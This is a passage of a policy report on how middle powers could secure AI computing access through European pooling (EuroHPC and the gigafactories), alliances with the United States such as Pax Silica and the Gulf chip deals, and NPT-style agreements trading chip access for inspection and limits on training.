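When considering membership, they rated seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and seven means of governing AI. The EU leads on five of the seven means of governance but is weak on nine of the eleven layers. Taiwan dominates chip fabrication but scores lowest on all seven means of governance. The ratings are their judgements, but the broad pattern is hard to dispute. They conclude that the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should each contribute what they do best, as France, Britain, Germany and Spain did by building different parts of Airbus aircraft.

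Under specialisation, a member that has built enough compute for itself has reason to withhold it while still benefiting from the coalition's weight in negotiations. García-Herrero and Dutta don't resolve this problem, but as a partial remedy they want members to agree on rules for data, audits, benefits and disputes before anyone pays for a building.

### How EuroHPC shares its machines

The closest working model is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which the EU and participating states established in 2018. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) places it in a European tradition of networks that let researchers use supercomputers in other countries. EuroHPC JU has deployed 12 supercomputers, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). One of them, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about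 24,000 H100s.

EuroHPC JU, a joint body, can own a supercomputer that is located in one country and used by many. One example is AI:AT, an AI supercomputer at a technical university in Vienna. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software* (2026) specifies that EuroHPC JU will own the machine and a separate organisation will operate it. For the largest machines, the EU pays up to half of the purchase price and receives machine time in proportion to its contribution. The host country and any partners that contributed funding share the remaining time.

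Researchers, companies and public bodies in the participating states apply for the EU's share through regular calls. A Portuguese laboratory can therefore use a machine in Finland without Portugal having to build one. EuroHPC JU also oversees 19 "AI factories", centres that give start-ups and smaller firms free support.

Davies and Vipra, who interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts, find that large general-purpose public machines are hard to coordinate and specify. Such projects may also spread money too thinly across different kinds of computing. When one machine serves both climate simulation and AI, neither group of users gets quite the hardware it would have chosen.

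Supporters of pooling often cite CERN, whose members pay for one set of accelerators in proportion to their means. Physicists in every member state can use the same results, but an hour of supercomputer time used by one country is unavailable to the others. EuroHPC's members therefore have to divide the hours, and each can use its portion for unrelated work.

The blueprint's partnership would be closer to CERN, because all its members could use the finished model. But CERN publishes its science, while leading AI developers protect their methods as trade secrets. The partnership would also have to guard its model from theft and decide who may sell it. CERN's main collider has been running since 2008, far longer than AI chips stay useful for frontier training.

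### The gigafactories

The EU has given up joint public ownership for its next, much larger machines. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), groups of companies and other investors will build and run up to seven gigafactories, each costing at least €4–5 billion. The EU and national governments will buy computing time from them for five years after each site opens. The EU may pay no more than 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment, and participating states must pay at least as much as the EU does.

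| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum at full size | 75,000 H100-equivalents, 120 MW | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 150 MW |
| EU payment, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU payment, both phases, at most | €500 million | €1 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

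Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion of the advertised €30 billion. Industry would pay most of the rest, and further EU money depends on the budget that begins in 2028. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand for private projects. Still, a small public payment may attract more than €20 billion of private investment, and the sites will be on European soil and under European law.

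The blueprint counts the gigafactories' full capacity, but governments will have a right to only a small part of it. With matching national payments, the first phase provides at least €2 billion across the seven sites. Assuming a round price of €3 per H100-hour, that would keep about 15,000 H100-equivalents running for the five years, or about 30,000 at half the price. The seven sites must open with 220,000 between them, so public bodies would hold between 7% and 14%, roughly the capacity of another JUPITER.

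The contract terms also make the sites an unreliable fallback. If a government wants a large block of chips at once, for instance to train a big model, the operator only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis". A coalition that wanted a reliable fallback would need a firm right to displace commercial customers, and would have to pay for it.

#### Where to build, and how long it takes

Governments like their money to be spent at home. EuroHPC JU expects the seven projects to cover at least seven member states, and allows a single project to have sites in several countries. Nokia and four other companies have used this option in a bid for sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026).

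Spreading the chips across several sites wins political support but makes it harder to train one very large model, because training works best when all the chips are close together. EuroHPC JU's compromise is sensible. Every cross-border project must have one site with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents when fully built, and the EU divides its payments among smaller sites according to how many chips each has. States without a site can still buy computing time.

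The programme has been slow. Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported in December that the formal tender would start only at the beginning of 2026. The tender opened on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November. EuroHPC JU then extended the deadlines, giving medium-sized projects until February so that governments could finish their budgets (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Winners will have up to 18 months to open after signing. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening, at least half a year later than the blueprint assumed and with less than half of the planned capacity.

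The chips should be up to date on opening day, since EuroHPC JU favours bids with the latest chips and uses H100s only as a unit for stating its minimum. Scale is the bigger worry. The 220,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.1% of the world's stock of compute by mid-2028 if that stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, or 0.2% if it only doubles each year. Public payments would continue until 2033, by which time the original chips will probably be too old for frontier training.

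#### American chips in European buildings

European rules can determine who runs a gigafactory, but not who makes its hardware. A company or public body under European control must lead each project, staff in the EU must operate the core systems, and operational data must stay in the EU. Large foreign cloud companies may still rent part of a site and run their own services without meeting most of these conditions, although the site's operator must screen their users. Bidders must plan to use European software within four years of opening, but European chips are optional.

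The main processors will therefore come from American designers (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*). The blueprint has the same weakness, because it explicitly assumes continued access to American hardware. If the United States blocked exports after the sites opened, the chips already there would keep running. But nearly two thirds of the minimum capacity is due only in the second phase, and the operators would have no comparable European chips to supply it.

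## Access through alliance with a leading AI state

The main processors in Europe's gigafactories will be American, whoever owns the buildings. Some governments accept this dependence and seek the best terms they can get by joining a group of states friendly to the supplier. The supplier is usually the United States, because China has few chips to spare. China also offers infrastructure and technical help to attract partners.

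### What each side needs

The United States has plenty of chips but is running short of power and sites for the data centres that house them. The most developed case for an alliance is *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper. It cites a forecast that AI data centres worldwide will use more than 100 gigawatts of power by 2030. The whole American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, and by one estimate it gained the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of steady supply between 2000 and 2023. Residents are also resisting new sites. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, all states that had welcomed the industry, have proposed bills to block them.

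Other countries have resources that the United States lacks. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sunshine and minerals. Japan and the Netherlands make chip-manufacturing equipment, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Some customers also need data centres close to home, either because privacy laws require it or because signals crossing an ocean would arrive too late for tasks such as controlling an industrial robot.

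Partners need chips and the investment and engineers that come with them. When the Carnegie paper appeared in June 2026, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large concentration of AI chips in operation.

A small group of friendly states can also move faster than the UN, which has been discussing a global fund since September 2024. The United States launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain group, in December 2025, and it had 24 members by June 2026. This comparison favors Pax Silica, however, because its members signed a political statement and were not asked for money.

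### The Carnegie coalition

Phillips-Robins and his co-authors want the United States to lead a loose network of democracies that build, use and govern advanced AI together. The network would have no treaty or headquarters, and its members would not have to agree on every aspect of AI policy. Members would fast-track planning and grid approval for each other's infrastructure investments, and invest jointly in parts of the supply chain that China dominates, such as the processing of critical minerals. They would also share research on AI safety and adopt common rules for reporting incidents.

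The same paper emphasises fast approval because, in its financial model, delay costs a data centre more than expensive electricity does. A partner would therefore mainly contribute sites with power that companies can use soon. In return it would get construction work, tax revenue and a say in how governments regulate AI. The United States would get room to expand, and would have less reason to fear that its allies might make their own deals with Beijing or form a bloc without it. France and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are already planning a joint AI data centre worth more than $30 billion.

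These measures would make it easier to build in partner countries, but none would by itself reserve chips for the host. An Australian site owned by Microsoft would leave Australia in much the same position as Brazil, with jurisdiction over machines that a foreign company runs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that such a site is still largely foreign infrastructure, and that the models running on it will fall behind without updates from the supplier. But they argue that a government can negotiate more easily with a company that has invested on its soil than with one that serves the country from abroad.

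They also compare hosts of AI data centres to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and argue that even a single-digit share of world supply would matter if its host could credibly threaten to take it offline. But a host that switched off an American data centre would hurt the ally that supplies its future chips, and probably its own users. The threat might deter the United States from cutting a partner off, but it would be hard to use for anything less serious.

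The proposal centres on democracies and gives the Gulf monarchies a smaller role. The Gulf states can build quickly because they can overrule local opposition and direct their utilities to put AI first. The paper's concerns are their ties to China, their interest in using AI for surveillance, and the danger of war. In March 2026 Iran struck two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Electricity is also a limit, since the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of American output.

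### From country tiers to individual deals

The United States has tried to run a worldwide system of access based on alliance, though only on paper. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted the world into three tiers:

- Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions.
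- Most other countries could each import about 50,000 H100-equivalents in total through 2027.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy essentially none.

Countries in the middle tier could get more chips in several ways. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the cap. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security could double its allowance to about 100,000. Companies that passed a security review could import still more. American cloud providers could build data centres in these countries if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, at least three quarters in the United States and the top tier combined, and no more than 7% in any one other country.

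The doubled allowance was an unusually clear exchange because it stated both the quantity of chips and the policies expected in return. But it only gave permission to buy. The rule did not require any company to sell chips to a middle-tier country, and a country at its limit would have had no claim on anyone in a shortage. The cap was also small, at about 0.25% of what chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

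The choice of countries for the top tier caused resentment. It included ten EU members but excluded the other 17, among them Poland and Portugal, although goods move freely across the EU. It also excluded India, Israel and Singapore. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. On the same day it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export controls.

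In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote AI exports instead of rationing them. Groups of American companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centre equipment, cloud services, models and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department selects packages, which other agencies can support with loans, guarantees and insurance. Buyers get help with financing and products that work together, but they also get most of their AI system from suppliers under one government's jurisdiction, which makes switching harder later.

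*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes turning this approach into a standing programme with allies. Separate transactions would become parts of one international framework, with formal oversight and common principles, which the United States would coordinate with its partners. Chavez fears that the deals could otherwise become "U.S.-led AI diffusion in name only", with American hardware serving purposes that the United States does not share. Common terms would also benefit partners, since each could see what the others had received. At present, a small country negotiating for chips has few published agreements to compare with its own.

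### The Gulf deals

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have gone furthest with individual deals. They have money, land and energy, and a few officials can commit all of these quickly. Chavez compares four projects as they stood in October 2025. Two involve G42, an Emirati AI company close to the government, and two involve Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

| Project | Who owns the site | Who operates it | American oversight |
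|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft runs the cloud | Export licences and a binding agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | G42 runs the buildings, and American firms are expected to run the AI systems | A partnership between the two governments, with security terms unsettled |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud | Ordinary export controls |
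| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | Ordinary export controls |

The Microsoft deal has the most detailed terms. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board. The companies then signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which both governments helped to negotiate but which binds only the two companies. G42 agreed to keep Chinese entities off the system and to follow American export law. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and disputes go to arbitration in London, with financial penalties available. Although the agreement did not require it, G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies.

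The text of that agreement is secret. The public terms are mostly promises by the recipient about security, with no comparable promises by the supplier about continued service. This is understandable, since the United States was worried about chips leaking to China and G42 badly wanted the chips. But a government using the deal as a model would need to add a commitment by the supplier to continue service.

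Stargate UAE is much larger. G42 is paying for a campus of ten square miles near Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of one gigawatt and about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies are its partners. Under a preliminary agreement between the governments, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. American firms with data centres in the country would get 400,000 of them and G42 the other 100,000.

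Under the UAE deal, the host might receive a fifth of the chips, a clearer figure than most deals offer. If each chip counts as two H100s, G42 alone would receive in one year about four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed the whole country through 2027 without special approval. The UAE did better by negotiating its own deal than it would have under a general system, but few other countries can pay for a campus like this.

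The licences came slowly and covered fewer chips than expected. When Chavez wrote, five months after Trump announced Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, the United States had not yet authorised the project's chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, about a third of what G42 had expected for a single year. Humain has said it wants to handle 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030, but its first planned order from Nvidia was for 18,000 chips, less than 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

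### What the United States sells to China

The value of being an American ally depends partly on what the United States sells to non-allies. Its policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, by requiring a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far more powerful chip, with 25% going to the government.

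The Commerce Department turned this into a formal rule in January 2026. Officials would consider applications for H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming denial, as before. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits to China under that rule, so allies kept an advantage of about one generation, but they had no control over its size. The American executive branch made all of these changes within nine months, and a partner that had given up Chinese suppliers in exchange for better access had no way to object when China's access improved. Most of the countries in the Carnegie study take two to three years to bring a data centre from approval to operation, so a project approved in January 2025 under the diffusion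 rule could have faced several different policies before its first chip was running.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica brings these relationships into something like an organisation. It is the State Department's effort to secure the supply chains behind AI, from mines and chip factories to power grids and ports. On 15 November 2026 members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a meeting convened by Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs.

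Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that the State Department's release lists all ten, as does the caption to the department's photograph in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Some press reports list only eight partners besides the United States. The list that Helberg gave the Financial Times, repeated in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), leaves out Singapore. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, so later counts may be higher.

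Pax Silica had 24 members in June 2026, according to a count by Helberg that Tao (2026) reported in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* for China's Global Times. At a summit in Washington that month, 36 countries endorsed a separate declaration on AI and supply chains, according to Free Press Journal's *Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

American policy has moved far since the diffusion rule. Five of the nine partners that signed (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the rule's capped middle tier less than two years earlier.

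The signatories agreed on a common way of identifying the sensitive technology and critical infrastructure they need to protect. Sensitive technology includes software, materials and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories promised to strengthen enforcement of their own national rules on both. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that the countries did not draw up a common list of controlled products or set binding limits on exports to China.

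The declaration proposes five working groups, which would deal with:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI across the main sectors of the economy
- supply-chain cooperation, from raw materials to finished systems
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI itself.

The signatories stressed "mutually beneficial access" to emerging technologies, and said that diversified supply chains would help countries keep access to critical technologies. Neither the State Department's account nor the press coverage describes a clause that guarantees any partner a number of chips, a share of a data centre or priority in a shortage. A supply-chain working group could one day negotiate such a clause. Under the published terms, a government that signed in November can take part in that discussion but received no compute by signing. The European Commission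 confirmed in June that the founding Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding either.

Little money has followed so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it planned to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full amount would be less than 1% of the estimated cost of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama, which may help to stop smuggling but would not directly give partners more computing power.

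### China's objection and its own offers

The day after the signing, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called AI the common property of humanity and said countries should not divide the field by ideology or form closed and exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, made the same complaint more sharply, accusing the ten governments of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

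The objection has some merit. The declaration does not name China, but its passages on economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfer are plainly aimed at China. The Gulf deals are more explicit, as the expected licences would ban Chinese technology and personnel from the sites. A country that wants good relations with both powers has to give something up to get the chips. But China also uses its own supplies as leverage. It began requiring export licences for several rare earths in 2025, and 박 reads the declaration partly as a response to China's control over their supply.

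China presents its alternative as open to everyone. It has promoted a Global AI Governance Initiative, an "AI+" programme for international cooperation and the World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish capable open models, which a government can run on whatever chips it has without permission from Beijing or Washington. For a country that mainly wants to use AI, this may be more valuable than membership of a supply-chain alliance.

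China's offers of hardware have been modest. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips, with 3,000 in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but with older chips and in quantities of a few thousand. An order of that size could support a university or a government service, but it would be far smaller than the 100,000 chips a year that G42 hoped to get from Nvidia.

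Much of this is because China makes few AI chips and its own companies want them. If China makes more chips, the offers could become much more serious. A recipient would then have to weigh the American warning about Huawei's chips against the American conditions it had avoided.

### Whether an alliance replaces one dependence with another

Critics in several countries argue that Pax Silica asks its members to reduce their reliance on China by relying more on the United States. Tao quotes Ding Chun, an economist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who expects Europe to face pressure to buy American products and American rules that apply on European territory. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in printing this view, but it also relays a French description of the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Some EU governments fear that broad American definitions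 of sensitive technology could limit their freedom to set their own policy.

Hosting data centres can also provoke opposition. The United States and the Philippine government plan a Pax Silica hub with AI data centres in the Philippines, and tens of thousands of people have protested against it. The hub would cover about 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). The Carnegie paper expresses hope that spreading data centres among allies will ease the backlash in the United States, but this may move some of the backlash to countries whose governments are less able to refuse the data centres.

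The critics' best evidence is the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Britain and Japan already belonged to Pax Silica, but their users lost access too. The order concerned models, not chips, but the same department licenses chip exports.

Supporters of an alliance acknowledge that members would depend on the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allied doubts about American reliability understandable, but argue that American technology, capital and leadership "remain indispensable". On this view, a middle power that stays out still needs American chips and has less influence over the terms on which it gets them. They add that a good coalition must offer partners more than a chance to "buy America", and that the United States has reason to treat partners well because it needs their factories, minerals and electricity.

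The reply is convincing about the present, since no other supplier could provide the chips in quantity. It is less convincing on why partners should accept mostly one-sided terms. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea make equipment and memory that the United States could not quickly replace, so they could reasonably ask for a written supply commitment in exchange for tightening their own export controls. A country that can offer only land and power has less bargaining power, because an American company that dislikes its terms can build elsewhere.

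## Access in exchange for limits and inspection

A country with no chip factories, minerals or spare power to offer could instead limit dangerous AI development on its territory and open its data centres to inspectors in return for assured access to chips or AI services. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Researchers have drafted several versions for AI, which differ on how much development members must give up and who could turn off the chips.

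### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the version closest to the nuclear original. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards.

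A member would first have to regulate its own developers. Companies would have to notify the government before any training run above a set size. In 2024 the usual threshold was about 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training. Companies would also have to assess the risks in advance, protect their models from theft, report on the use of their largest data centres, and let independent testers examine models before release. The government would have to track the advanced chips in the country.

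In return, buyers in that country could keep importing advanced chips. Like the American diffusion rule, this only gives permission to buy. The agency's work on access, such as training and help with infrastructure, might also help poorer members, but Belfield does not give a budget or quantity for it.

The agency would begin by checking what companies publish against the rules and independent tests. Later it could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip busy with an undeclared training run might not answer in time. Eventually inspectors could visit the largest sites and check a sample of chips for tampering. These steps could take a long time. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model for its inspection agreements.

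States outside the agreement could not buy the best chips in large numbers until they complied, and stockpiling would not help them for long. Only the few governments that host the key suppliers would need to enforce the rule. It would not affect ordinary electronics, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips are state-of-the-art AI chips.

Belfield would build the system in stages. Six companies could start a registry that gave every advanced chip an identity number. Auditors would then trace chips from owner to owner, and manufacturers would add security features. Imports would depend on a state's standing with the agency only in the last stage.

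The plan's incentive to join has weakened somewhat since 2024. It depended on American export controls continuing for the foreseeable future, so that outsiders had something to gain by joining. But the United States has since become willing to consider some sales to China, and the Gulf states have negotiated their own deals. A state that can buy chips this way has little reason to accept inspection of its AI industry.

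### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines similar regulation and export controls with a duty to share the benefits of AI. The title refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on nuclear energy. States that gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for other states, partly to compensate those states for the cost of regulation. Recipients could choose between subsidised use of finished models, help in adapting them, reserved capacity for running them, training for their own experts, and cash. Recipients would also help write the terms from the start, because some people in poorer countries feel that earlier schemes, such as the IAEA's, delivered less than they promised.

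Reserved capacity would come much closer to assured access than a right to import would. O'Keefe does not say how much capacity each state would get, and warns that arms control bodies have often been short of money.

Members would negotiate common standards and apply them through their own laws. To check compliance, the organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful states would use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing both hardware and software.

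Expelling a state from the agreement would not recover what it had already received. A member could accept chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), leave the agreement and use them as it liked. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that remain safe to have shared if the recipient defects. Computing capacity hosted in another country meets that requirement, unlike chips on the recipient's own soil, because the host can cut off access. But that is also why recipients worried about being cut off would prefer to have the chips at home.

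### Keeping existing AI while halting new development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) as a threat to human survival, has proposed a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold Belfield describes, possibly for decades. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, while smaller runs could proceed without it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

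Members could keep using existing AI, including current versions of services such as ChatGPT, and the technical body could make exceptions for specialised systems in fields such as medicine. Within 120 days, every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips, though some might have to move small clusters into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

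Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit. Scaling their figures gives the times for larger machines.

| Machine | Time to reach 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 H100s | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 24,000 H100s, about the size of Europe's JUPITER | 7 minutes | 12 hours |

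Under these rules, even the hundred or so chips that a poor country might receive from the proposed Global Fund for AI would need monitoring. The JUPITER supercomputer could reach the threshold for banned training in half a day. The frontier model that the Oxford blueprint proposes middle powers train together would be illegal, but Europe's gigafactories could still run existing models.

The United States and China would control the system as the only initial members of its Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body underneath it. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every medium-sized training run in writing. The technical body would also have to approve each transfer of AI chips, and would normally allow sales between members and block sales to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored chips through the cloud, but Scher and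 colleagues suggest that the agreement could end this too.

Membership would not make a country's access secure. If the technical body decided it could not reliably verify what a data centre was doing, the operator would have to switch off the chips, even if the operator had broken no rule. The Council might also be able to disable them remotely. And it could limit the number of AI chips the world makes each year, with no rule for dividing the reduced supply.

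The draft would also restrict research into faster chips and better ways of making them. If that worked, chips would go out of date far more slowly, and a promise of a fixed number of chips would keep its value longer. But countries with few chips when the agreement began would depend on whatever expansion the Council allowed, while the United States would start with most of the world's compute.

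Letting members run existing models is safe only while those models can do little to advance AI research by themselves. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025, but the claim is much harder to defend for the models of late 2026. They warn that monitoring what models do may become very difficult, or impossible, as AI improves. The longer governments wait, the less existing AI they may be able to leave in general use under such an agreement.

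### Withdrawing access by degrees

Cutting off a country's chips is a severe penalty for a minor breach such as a late report. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) instead proposes a body similar to the IAEA that would respond to breaches in stages. A first breach would lead to compulsory corrections and closer monitoring. If the breach continued, the body would suspend the state's certification, which would restrict the state's connections to other certified infrastructure. The body would refer only serious or repeated violations to an enforcement body. Governments could then impose export controls and withdraw access to "governed compute pools", shared capacity that operates under the agreed rules.

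This plan also uses compute pools as a reward. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions alone push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and downloaded models that nobody monitors. Subsidised access to monitored machines would keep more users where auditors could see their activity. Regional bodies under organisations such as the African Union or Mercosur would carry out the inspections, so that poorer countries had some control over the checks they were subject to. Several governments would have to agree before anyone could throttle or disable chips, and the rules would expire unless members renewed them.

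The graduated response would protect members from being hastily cut off by one powerful state. But a large training run takes months, and a determined violator could finish one while the body was still moving from closer monitoring to suspension.

### What inspectors could verify today

All of these plans require inspectors to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for doing this and finds that the ones ready for use are mostly conventional. Inspectors can visit data centres, read power meters, and study customs data and cloud companies' billing records. Software has also recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though in tests where the operator was not trying to hide it.

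Two further tools need engineering work but no new science. One is a chip registry like Belfield's. The other estimates a chip's location from how fast it responds to a coded message, since no signal can travel faster than light. A network of several dozen servers could detect smuggling this way for less than $1 million over several years.

The tools that a treaty between rivals needs most are the least ready. They include on-chip meters that count operations, cryptographic records that prove how a developer trained a model, and off-switches that a state could not defeat even if it physically held the chip. Ansari cites estimates that development will take 18 months to four years, and that it will take another four years before enough chips have the new features. Ansari concludes that the most important mechanisms are at least six to eight years away.

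An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore rely on human inspectors. Inspecting a few hundred large sites in person is feasible, and Scher and colleagues assume that inspectors would have continuous access at first. But it is laborious, and governments would worry about foreign inspectors learning military or commercial secrets. Waiting for better technology, however, risks negotiating too late. A few states can impose such rules because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and in the scenarios Ansari considers, that concentration lasts until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

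Imperfect security features may be enough if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals the IAEA uses on nuclear material. Remote off-switches face a political problem that engineering cannot solve, because they would give a foreign authority power over the infrastructure of states that import chips. The IAEA, by comparison, cannot shut down a reactor remotely. A country's access would hardly be assured if another government could end it remotely, and proposals to share that power among many governments are still only concepts.

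### Whether access buys restraint

A state with assured access may feel less need to race to build its own frontier AI, but it may also use the access to catch up. Game theory gives some guidance on when each outcome is more likely.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind (the laggard) is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is capable, it may deploy even while behind. The first result is a reason for caution about sharing anything that closes the gap, because the laggard stops holding back once it catches up.

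*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain similar to the one in these proposals. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes last without outside enforcement, because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards for coming first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. This is probably because a close rival would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share.

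In that model, the leader shares knowledge from other fields. Sharing chips is riskier because they are a direct input to the technology the laggard has promised not to develop. Finished AI services for hospitals or farms fit the model better because they give the recipient something to lose without helping it much towards the frontier. Monitored cloud time falls somewhere between chips and finished services.

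*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that excluding a capable rival could make that rival take more risks. In the experiment, people played a game in which they chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. However, governments deliberate far more than players in a game, and the result does not show that help from the leader would have made anyone more careful.

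The value of offering access depends on whose restraint it would secure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. China's restraint therefore matters most, but access to American chips seems unlikely to secure it. Belfield expects an agency of American allies without China, partly because China objects to the export controls and the United States fears espionage. In the stricter draft, China would stop mainly because the United States stopped too.

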